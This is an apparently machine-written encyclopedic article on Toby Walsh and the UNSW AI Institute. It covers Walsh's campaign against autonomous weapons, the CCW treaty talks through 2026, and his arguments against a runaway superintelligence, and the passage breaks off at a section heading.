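# Toby Walsh and the UNSW AI Institute: autonomous weapons, AI risk and regulation

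## The UNSW AI Institute and its chief scientist

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist and Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). He is also chief scientist of the UNSW AI Institute, or UNSW.ai, which the university opened in September 2022 to connect its researchers in AI, data science and machine learning. He is best known for his part in public debate. He has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, written popular books and articles on whether superintelligent machines threaten humanity, and urged the Australian government to pass AI laws, including while he was a member of its temporary AI expert group.

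An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that picks out a vehicle and strikes it without anyone's approval is an autonomous weapon, but one that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not. A superintelligence is a machine much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term excludes even very large disasters if people could recover from them.

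Walsh studied theoretical physics and mathematics at Cambridge and then AI at Edinburgh, where Alan Bundy supervised his doctorate. His technical research is in constraint programming, satisfiability and social choice, all of which can be illustrated with an exam timetable. If a school has three exams and two time slots, and every pair of exams has at least one student in common, then none of the 2³ = 8 possible timetables works, because each makes some student sit two exams at once. With 40 exams and 10 slots there are 10⁴⁰ possibilities, too many for a computer to try one at a time. In constraint programming, people write the problem as a set of rules, and a general-purpose solver searches for an answer, discarding whole blocks of timetables as soon as one choice breaks a rule. Satisfiability expresses the same kind of problem in logic. "Exam A is in the morning" becomes a statement that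 is true or false, each clash becomes a formula, and the question is whether any combination of true and false makes all the formulas hold. Social choice is the study of methods, such as voting, for turning many people's preferences into one decision. It applies when several timetables would work and the students disagree about which is best.

This branch of AI differs from the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from data instead of searching under explicit rules. Walsh is highly regarded in the field. He helped edit the standard handbooks on constraint programming and on satisfiability, was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and received the Association for Constraint Programming's research excellence award in 2015. He was also scientific director of NICTA, the national research centre for information technology that later became part of Data61.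 His books for general readers are *It's Alive!* (2017), *2062* (2018), *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), *Faking It* (2023) and *The Shortest History of AI* (2025).

### Launch and aims

UNSW launched the institute on 13 September 2022 at its Kensington campus. The UNSW AI Institute's (2022) programme for the day listed politicians, public servants and companies as well as academics. Victor Dominello, then the New South Wales minister for digital government, was scheduled to give a welcome message, and Stela Solar, director of the federal National AI Centre, a keynote. The programme also included slots for Google, Nvidia, Canva and Deloitte, a demonstration by the university's robot football team and, during coffee, a stall of Walsh's books.

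Haris Aziz, the interim director, said in Inside State Government's *UNSW launches AI Institute* that the university wanted the institute to link disciplines in teaching and research, take part in public dialogue on AI, and commercialise the university's research. Attila Brungs, the vice-chancellor, added that it should encourage debate about AI's limitations, "including appropriate regulation". In AuManufacturing's *UNSW AI Institute launched*, Walsh called this the most exciting time of his 40-year career and said the institute's role was to help bring the technology out of the laboratory and make sure that people deploy it responsibly.

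The UNSW AI Institute's *About us* page gives a longer list of aims, including coordinating bids for research funding, taking part in technical standards, helping staff and students start companies, and giving outsiders an easy "front door" to the university. According to the same page, the institute was set up because UNSW already had more than 300 researchers working on AI and related techniques, spread over a dozen or more centres and labs, with nothing to bring them together.

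### Members, staff and money

On its home page, the UNSW AI Institute claims to support more than 300 academics and over 50 research groups, labs and centres. The National AI Centre's directory entry, *UNSW AI Institute*, gives a figure of more than 350 researchers. Nearly all of these people work for the faculties rather than the institute, and most of the groups would exist without it.

Under the UNSW AI Institute's *AI Institute Membership Guide*, academics and research students can apply to become full or associate members, while people in industry, government or the general public can become "friends". Full members get help with grants and partnerships and a place on the website. In return, the institute expects them to acknowledge it in relevant publications, attend its events and contribute to work across disciplines. They can leave at any time. Membership is not an employment contract,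 and the institute looks much more like a professional network with a small leadership team than a laboratory.

The institute does not state its budget or name a principal funder on its home page, in its statement of aims or in its membership guide. The visible research money belongs to particular academics and centres. Mary-Anne Williams, a former deputy director, lists on her UNSW profile a $540,000 grant for 2026 to 2029 from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the main national funder of university research outside medicine. The investigators are Williams and David Teece of the University of California, Berkeley. Five of the institute's affiliated groups have "ARC" in their names. The institute also offers businesses joint development projects, consulting studies and executive training, and has an AI Solutions Lab for turning research into products, but it publishes no income for any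 of these. It is probably cheap to run compared with the research it advertises, though this is inferred from how it is organised, not from accounts.

### What the researchers work on

The UNSW AI Institute's *Affiliate groups* page has 48 entries, about half of them in the Faculty of Engineering. Many of the groups study other subjects, such as solar cells, harmful algae, genomics, water or astrobiology, and use AI at most as a tool. Others study AI itself or its effects. Walsh is the contact for the Algorithmic Decision Theory Research Group, whose name fits his work on computation and collective choice. Flora Salim's CRUISE group works on learning from sensor data and on whether AI systems are fair, robust and able to explain their outputs. It had more than fourteen doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers, according to CRUISE's *Prof Flora Salim (Group Leader)*. The UNSW Business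 AI Lab, which Williams founded in 2022, counts more than 80 researchers. One of its themes is "equitable and responsible" AI, including how to align AI with human values and manage data legally.

How much of this work counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Researchers mostly use the term for work on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm that their developers did not intend. No group on the list has AI safety in its name. The closest is the Trusted Autonomy Group at UNSW Canberra, the university's campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The work on fairness and robustness at CRUISE and the Business AI Lab overlaps with safety, but it mostly concerns the reliability of systems in ordinary use rather than the loss of control over powerful ones. The National AI Centre's entry describes the institute as focused on "safe, ethical and human-centred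 AI", which is accurate only if "safe" includes all of this work. The institute doesn't break down its research by topic, so any percentage would be a guess. Safety in the narrower sense looks like a small part of its research, although individual members may work on it outside a dedicated group.

Defence work is much easier to find. The UNSW Defence Research Institute is an affiliated group, and UNSW's *AI, ML and trusted autonomous systems* page lists simulated human performance for military exercises, deep learning for robot control, and a large indoor area for testing ground and aerial vehicles. None of these is a weapon, and many military uses of autonomy don't involve choosing targets. Still, Walsh campaigns against autonomous weapons while the network he serves as chief scientist includes people who do AI research for armed forces, which is one good reason not to assume its members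 share his position.

### Who runs it

Walsh has been chief scientist since the launch, but the director has changed at least twice. Michael Thielscher became director after Aziz's interim term, and Sue Keay succeeded him in early 2025, when she moved from Queensland after two decades in robotics, as Brookes reported in *Gig Guide*. According to UNSW's *Dr Sue Keay* profile, she has a doctorate in earth sciences and founded Robotics Australia Group, the robotics industry's peak body. Unlike Walsh, whose background is in theory and algorithms, Keay has a background in building up an industry.

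Keay and Walsh very likely still held their posts in late 2026. The institute's home page lists Keay as director and Walsh as chief scientist. Brungs (2026) called Keay "head of our AI Institute" in a speech to Sydney business leaders on 3 June, and Medianet (2026) carried a UNSW notice in February that identified Walsh as chief scientist.

Williams is no longer a deputy director. Her UNSW profile describes her as chief AI scientist at the Commonwealth Bank and "previously" deputy director, and dates her leadership of the Business AI Lab from 2022 to 2026. Alex Antic became a deputy director in May 2025, according to Everingham (2025) in *The Gig Guide*, which reported his appointment to head AI strategy at UNSW Canberra the same day. UNSW's *Mr Alex Antic* page still lists him as a deputy director. Salim was deputy director for engagement at the launch, and her group's page still lists her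 as deputy director. Neither page is dated, so Antic and Salim are probably, but not certainly, the deputies in late 2026.

The members on the UNSW AI Institute's *External Advisory Board* list come from government, industry and other universities. They include Aurelie Jacquet, who chairs the Australian standards committee on AI, and Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher at Stanford. The board gives the institute contacts in government and standards work, but it does not amount to a policy programme.

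### Policy work in the institute's own name

The institute's aims include public dialogue on law and policy, and the National AI Centre's entry for it lists "national policy development" as part of its work. But the institute has published little on policy under its own name.

Australian universities usually press their views on government through written submissions to consultations or parliamentary inquiries. UNSW lists 37 submissions for 2023 to 2025, none under the institute's name. Two have AI in their titles, one on generative AI in schools and universities and one on the federal proposal for mandatory guardrails (binding safety requirements) for AI in high-risk settings. Members of the institute may well have contributed, since the university's central Government Relations and Policy team coordinates the submissions and draws on experts from across UNSW.

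Some affiliated groups take their own policy positions, separately from the AI Institute. The Allens Hub, a centre for technology law, and UNSW's Disability Innovation Institute made a joint submission to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI. Their *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI* argues that legislators should deal with problems such as discrimination and disinformation wherever they arise, not only where AI causes them, and that Australia should learn from other countries' laws without copying their flaws.

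The institute's work in its own name is mostly outreach and business partnership. It holds events, sends out newsletters and has a podcast, *Surfing the datawave*. In the episode *Chatting with Sue Keay*, Sequoiah-Grayson interviewed the new director about robots, education and technology in the Asia-Pacific. Other UNSW bodies run some of the university's AI debates. The Australian Human Rights Institute organised a panel on AI and human rights at the Art Gallery of New South Wales in September 2026, and its notice, *Has AI and big tech opted out of human rights?* (2026), billed Walsh as a panellist.

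Keay's public statements come closest to an institute line, since she makes them as director. Her main theme is sovereign AI, the idea that Australia should build and control some of its own AI rather than rent all of it from abroad. In her August 2025 article *Australia at the AI crossroads*, she asked for shared computing facilities on Australian soil, publicly co-funded models trained on Australian data, and government purchasing that favours local work. She also wanted independent evaluation and "safety-audited" models, so her programme includes some regulation, but its main focus is investment. In UNSW's *How artificial intelligence can best boost Australia’s future living standards* (2026), she argued that AI could lift productivity, but that much of the gain could flow offshore without strategic investment and control. Brungs has also passed on her forecast that smaller models built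 for particular fields will replace ChatGPT and Claude, which would leave room for Australia to compete. No institute policy paper backs these opinions, and nothing suggests that the institute's 300 academics, across seven faculties and campuses, have agreed to them.

The same caution applies even more to Walsh. He appeared before the joint select committee on AI on 21 October 2026. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) introduced him as a UNSW professor, and the senator who quarrelled with him was complaining about a newspaper column he had written. Walsh also helped release the first open letter against autonomous weapons, his best-known cause, in 2015, seven years before UNSW.ai opened.

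## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

Walsh told a British parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)* that he had organised debates on AI in weapons at the field's two leading conferences in 2013 and 2014. His campaign reached the wider public on 28 July 2015, when he and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, announced an open letter warning about autonomous weapons at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. More than eleven years later, no treaty bans these weapons.

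### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

The signatories thought armies would be able to deploy such weapons within years, not decades. If any major military power pushed ahead, they said, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", because the weapons need no rare materials and every significant power could mass-produce them cheaply. The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also thought that machines that pick their victims by criteria would be well suited to assassination or to killing members of one ethnic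 group. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines could save the owner's troops, but said that this would make it easier to go to war. They concluded that governments should prevent the arms race by banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

That last phrase is narrower than the definition because the word "offensive" excludes systems such as the ship-mounted guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. But the letter gives no test for telling offence from defence, and a drone that patrols a border and fires on whoever crosses it could count as either. The letter also doesn't define meaningful human control or explain how anyone would verify a ban.

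By 29 July 2015, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed the letter, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, chairs the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that hosts the letter. The total had passed 20,000 by August 2017, and the letter's page now shows 34,378. Fewer than one in seven of the early signatories were AI or robotics researchers, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion. The signatures of 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies are better evidence of support within the profession.

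### More letters, a boycott and an entry ban

Walsh was a key organiser of a second letter, which he released in Melbourne in August 2017. This time the signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a reprint of the UNSW press release, called it the first joint stance by companies in the industry. The release described the letter as a call for a ban, but the letter was vaguer and asked the United Nations "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

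Walsh timed it for the day government experts were due to start formal talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the UN had postponed the meeting because states had not paid their dues. In the release, he credited the 2015 letter with helping to push the issue up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. The letter may have helped, but states had been discussing these weapons informally under the CCW since 2014, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been lobbying them since 2013.

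In November 2017 Walsh and more than 100 other AI researchers in Australia wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, asking that Australia support a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 200 of their Canadian colleagues sent Justin Trudeau a similar letter. Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, called a ban "premature" in March 2018, SBS reported, but in 2019 Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts towards one.

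The KAIST boycott was the campaign's quickest success. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a military AI centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In April Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or collaborate with it until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin did so almost at once, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. The centre stayed open and continued military work such as navigation for undersea vehicles. Walsh had won a promise about a loosely defined standard from an institution that depends on foreign academics' goodwill, and an army or an arms company would have much less to lose from such a boycott.

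Walsh had also spoken several times at the United Nations by March 2017 (Walsh 2017, *Beware the Killer Robots*). In June 2022 Russia barred him and 120 other Australians indefinitely, as part of its retaliation for sanctions over Ukraine. The list included journalists, business people and defence figures. Walsh attributes his inclusion to his campaigning, which had included criticism of Russian claims about an AI-equipped landmine.

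### Would robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not panic or take revenge. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin points to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. If machines could do better, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths, so Arkin has preferred a moratorium until they can do so.

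Walsh argued his side in UNSW's *AI weaponry should be banned from the battlefield* (2023). The laws of war require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and he said nobody can build machines that draw such subtle distinctions. He called the battlefield "the worst possible place to put a robot", since the enemy is trying to fool it. This is a good objection to the machines of 2023, but it depends on the state of technology, so Arkin could accept it and still expect it to stop being true as machines improve.

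Russell, Tegmark and Walsh gave a better reply in an exchange in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine, in the summer of 2015. Evan Ackerman, a journalist there, had answered the open letter by arguing that no ban could stop a technology with such low barriers to entry, and that people should work on making armed robots ethical instead. The three pointed out a tension in his argument, which assumed that trained soldiers of law-abiding states break the rules often enough for robots to improve on them, but that dictators and terrorists would never program a robot to break those rules. Better sensors do nothing to prevent such misuse. The reply still leaves room for a narrower version of Arkin's view, in which states with lawful armies could use approved systems under strict rules.

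Walsh's other arguments would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. One is about accountability. Only people can be held legally responsible, so there may be nobody to punish when a machine kills unlawfully. In Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Glen Schafer, who used to run an Australian defence research centre on autonomous systems, disputes this. He agrees that a machine can't be put on trial, but thinks a complete record of its data and decisions would let investigators establish whether its use complied with the law. Such a record would help investigators find the cause of an unlawful killing, but it is much less clear whether a court could then convict a commander who neither intended nor foresaw it.

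Walsh regards the moral argument as perhaps the strongest. "You can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die," he said in a *New York Times* profile that NZ Herald republished. He thinks societies tolerate killing in war because those who kill also risk their own lives, and a machine has no life to risk. But this argument would also apply to remotely piloted drones, which the 2015 letter does not cover, because a pilot on another continent isn't at risk either.

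### What meaningful human control requires

Most of these disputes are about the standard in the letter's last line, meaningful human control. It means that a person keeps real judgement over each use of force, but governments disagree about how much judgement that is. On a strict reading, someone must look at each target and approve the strike. A looser reading would allow many systems that the strict one rules out, because a commander only has to choose the area, the hours and the type of target in advance, and the weapon finds the individual targets.

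Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics and Walsh's colleague at UNSW, doubts that the strict version is useful. He told Powell that keeping a "human in the loop" requires a reliable communications link, and an army with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. He added that nobody really knows whether the human would improve the results, because operators tend to accept what an automated system suggests (automation bias). Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he says the main danger is commanders who trust their AI tools too much.

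These are good reasons to think that a person's approval can be an empty formality, but they don't show that removing the person is harmless. Campaigners could reply that the risk of empty approval is why the control has to be "meaningful". They would then have to say how much time an operator must have and how much the operator must know, which the 2015 letter didn't specify.

### Could a ban work?

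Verification is the hardest practical problem. A quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge can send video to a pilot who decides when to strike, or it can run a program that makes that decision. An inspector cannot tell which by looking at the hardware, and the owner can make a piloted quadcopter autonomous by loading new software.

Walsh usually answers by comparing autonomous weapons with chemical weapons. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from his book *2062*, he wrote that chemical weapons are also cheap and easy to make, but states have banned them. He argues that states do not need to keep autonomous weapons to deter violations, just as they do not need to keep nerve gas, because they already have military, economic and diplomatic ways to punish violators.

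The comparison with chemical weapons does answer Ackerman's claim that cheap technology cannot be banned. It also helps with a problem in the 2015 argument, which was about preventing an arms race and so loses force once one has started. States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, after armies had used them widely in the First World War, so a ban can still be agreed after a weapon has been used. A ban can also be worth having even if some states break it, as Syria did with sarin.

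The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker on verification and on military value. Inspectors can visit chemical factories and watch stockpiles burn, and by 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Nobody can verify the destruction of software in this way. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, which shows that states will sign a ban they can't check, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret programme. Military value differs because a country does not need nerve gas to defend itself against nerve gas, but it might well need fast autonomous defences against a swarm of autonomous drones. The letter's restriction to "offensive" weapons deals with this only if someone can distinguish them from defensive ones.

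The ban on blinding lasers, which the 2015 letter also mentions, is the closest legal precedent. States agreed to it in 1995, under the CCW, before any army had deployed such lasers widely. But it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep their laser range-finders and target markers, so they gave up very little. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in almost every kind of weapon, and the war in Ukraine has made it more useful.

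For that reason, The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, from an Australian defence think tank, describes an outright ban as increasingly unrealistic. This objection is more serious than Ackerman's because it concerns what governments want, not just what engineers can build. A narrower ban, such as one on weapons that target people, would restrict armies less. It would also be compatible with Walsh's statement in the same extract that regulation has to begin with deciding that using these weapons to kill people is unacceptable.

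### Autonomy in recent wars

Drone pilots need a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam it. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that can finish the attack by itself. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, reports that such drones became increasingly common at the front over 2025 and that Ukrainian units used autonomous and semi-autonomous models. So armies are giving up human control when it is hardest to keep, which is the other side of Baker's point about communications links.

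On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. An experimental AI system was guiding the drone, according to Meduza's summary of the story, *NYT* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed with no human in the loop. There are earlier claims from other wars, including a report by UN experts that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The UN experts did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone autonomously.

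Accounts differ on how autonomous the Zaporizhzhia drone was. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, wrote that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control. The Insider reported that operators had sent the aircraft to that petrol station, and that the AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target only in the last stretch. Both accounts fit the 2015 definition, since software made the final selection. Under The Insider's account, however, a supporter of the looser standard could argue that people had kept control, because they chose the place and the type of target.

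The drone crashed into a wall on its way to the target, according to Kramer (2026) in *The New York Times*, so the deaths are better evidence for Walsh's point about unreliable robots in a hostile setting than for the scenario he stresses most, a machine deciding who should die. Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, adds that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The strike also supports the 2015 letter's points about cost and access. Semafor noted that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

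The US war with Iran in 2026 raised a different issue, the use of AI in targeting. Steven Feldstein said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the scale of AI targeting with Maven, a system made by Palantir, set the war apart. "What we're seeing in this current conflict is decisions being handed to machines," Walsh told The New Daily (2026) in March, calling it a "critical turning point". The same article reported that the US military was using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse intelligence and speed up strikes. But software that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer really decides. Walsh's remark is accurate about such software only to the extent that the officer's approval has become automatic, which is the danger Horowitz describes.

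On 27 February, the day before that war began, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

Walsh continues to campaign against autonomous weapons while accepting that armies will use AI. He became a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and said after a meeting in The Hague that "AI is the future of warfare", according to UNSW's *AI Insider*. In Powell's *Drones, AI weapons ‘third revolution in warfare’*, he said that large swarms of AI drones can overwhelm almost any opponent, and called the crewed F-35 fighter "a very expensive piece of kit". This is consistent with the 2015 letter, which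 allowed for military AI that protects people. But states are less likely to give up these weapons if they are highly effective.

### Australia's position

Australia has taken part in the Geneva talks from the beginning and has opposed a new treaty for almost as long. It told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch (2024) contrasted this position with Australia's earlier role in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In April 2025 the campaign group SafeGround (2025) found that Australia still insisted no new law was necessary. Powell reported the same in 2026 and grouped Australia with Russia and the United States.

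The Australian government argues that existing humanitarian law already governs every weapon. SBS reported that the country's defence force has a policy that machines alone will never decide to kill, so in practice the government accepts a version of the principle that it won't put into a treaty. Australia is also spending $1.7 billion on the Ghost Shark, an underwater drone, and more than $2 billion on the Ghost Bat, an aircraft that shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial in late 2025. Both can carry out strikes. Whether either would count as an autonomous weapon depends on how its operators use it.

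Australia argues for keeping the discussions in the CCW because the right experts and states take part in it. In May 2025 it delivered a joint statement for 21 countries, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2025), which warned that a process outside the CCW's expert group "would take us backwards". Canada signed the statement despite Trudeau's earlier instruction. By October 2026 three other signatories, France, Germany and Italy, were calling for treaty negotiations, though still within the CCW.

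### The treaty talks

The General Assembly voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and 166 to 3 a year later to hold consultations in New York. In November 2025 a third resolution passed in committee by 156 to 5, with the United States joining Russia in voting against it. The resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not legally binding.

The expert group in Geneva, meanwhile, worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft list of elements for a possible agreement. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate from that text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that support a binding agreement in general.

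Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one party can block a decision. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as the main powers resisting new binding rules, in order to keep their flexibility and military edge. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. The United States preferred to leave controls to individual states, and Britain did not back the Irish proposal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised a report in *The Guardian*.

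The CCW Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the next morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the treaty's supporters had given up the promise of a protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the text. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status.

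Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press described the outcome in much the same way. Its report, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass was half full or half empty. The half-full view has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only "elements of an instrument", while the new one covers the instrument itself and sets a date of 2028. But Russia and the United States each keep a veto over the result, so the chance of a binding ban from this process by 2028 looks small.

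Tegmark concluded in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that frustrated states should take the issue to another forum. That could be the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, or a separate conference of willing governments like the one that produced the 1997 landmine treaty. Either route would probably produce a treaty sooner, but very likely without Russia or the United States. The landmine treaty is somewhat encouraging, because it reduced the trade in landmines and made them disreputable even though neither country joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

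## Walsh on superintelligence and human extinction, 2016 to 2026

Walsh's case against autonomous weapons never depended on superintelligence, since a weapon can kill people without being smarter than they are. For years he was less alarmed about superintelligence than many of his peers. He expected machines to overtake people, but not suddenly, and he doubted that they would wipe out humanity. By 2026 he expected machines to overtake people about two decades sooner than he had before, and he had published *God AI*, a book largely about whether AI could end humanity.

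### Six arguments against a runaway

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and most people now call it the technological singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) defined it as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent and its intelligence starts growing exponentially, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

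Walsh thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he considered runaway growth in machine intelligence improbable and gave six arguments against it. Before making them, he warned that whether intelligence "explodes" depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that goes 10, 100, 1,000 grows exponentially, but its logarithm goes 1, 2, 3. He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that some reasonable scale exists.

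Walsh's "fast-thinking dog" argument concerns the speed advantage of chips over neurons. A dog that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the obvious reply that a machine might also form better mental representations than ours, so its thinking would improve in quality as well as speed. Walsh's argument is therefore a good answer only to the claim that faster hardware would be enough.

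Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is only one part of a spectrum that starts around the level of a cockroach, so there is no reason for runaway growth in machine intelligence to begin at the human level. One possible reason is that humans are the only animals that design AI, and a machine that matched them could do that work itself. Walsh replied that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that is clever enough to start the process, which is the point in dispute. He's right, but his reply leaves the question open and doesn't show that a singularity is improbable.

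Walsh counted the "meta-intelligence" argument among his strongest. He argued that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn, which people find much harder. Deep learning had produced much better speech recognition by 2016, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from human researchers, not from the speech recognisers.

The argument from diminishing returns is the most mathematical. Suppose a machine starts at 100 on some agreed scale of intelligence, its first redesign adds 50 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its score rises to 150, 175, 187.5 and 193.75, and reaches about 199.9 after ten redesigns. The machine can keep improving forever without reaching 200, double its starting score, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, with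 r below 1, the total gain cannot exceed g/(1 − r). Walsh added that the problems may also get harder as the machine improves, as some people think has happened in theoretical physics.

This result depends heavily on r. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the ceiling rises from 200 to 600. Gains can also shrink forever without producing a ceiling. If the second redesign adds a half of 50, the third a third of 50 and the fourth a quarter, the machine passes 200 at the fourth redesign and eventually passes any number, although it needs about 37 million redesigns to reach 1,000. So the example shows only that self-improvement can level off. Even then, if 100 is the level of the ablest human, a machine stuck just below 200 might still be far too capable for people to control.

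The last two arguments are about limits. Physics limits every thinking machine, and intelligence may have other, undiscovered limits. Walsh admitted that these limits could be far above human level, but saw little reason to assume so. Computational complexity is a more definite limit. A program that checks every order in which a van could visit 20 addresses takes 21 times as long with one more address. If computers double in speed every year, it takes more than four years of progress to make up for that extra address. Some problems can't be solved by any computer, however fast. But as Walsh noted, these results are mostly about worst cases, and practical AI relies on shortcuts. People are subject to the same limits, so complexity doesn't stop a machine from becoming much better than people at science or hacking.

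Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He had made similar arguments a year before Walsh, but still leaned towards thinking a singularity would happen. A more basic objection is that the danger may not require a singularity. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research wrote that they didn't expect exponential progress in general, and expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted safety research to start early because it would probably take decades. If they are right, Walsh's six arguments are reasons to expect more warning, but not a good outcome.

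### The pace of progress by 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year. When a quantity keeps doubling, each gain is twice the last, rather than half of it as in Walsh's example.

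Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Using OpenAI's published data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power and data suggest that the decline should have slowed. The prediction of diminishing returns therefore did badly over the decade after 2016.

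Walsh's warning about scales still applies. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model with twice the time horizon is not twice as intelligent in any obvious sense.

The meta-intelligence argument is harder to judge, because neither measure shows how much of the progress came from AI itself. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation, which make up much of AI research. So Walsh's observation that learning systems don't help improve learning systems is very likely out of date. But people still direct the research, and companies have spent vastly more on it, so fast progress alone doesn't show that a self-sustaining runaway has begun. OpenAI wrote only that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The singularity that Walsh defined has not happened, but calling it "improbable" now looks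 too strong. His arguments about ultimate limits are unaffected, since nobody knows how high those limits are.

### From 2062 to 2042

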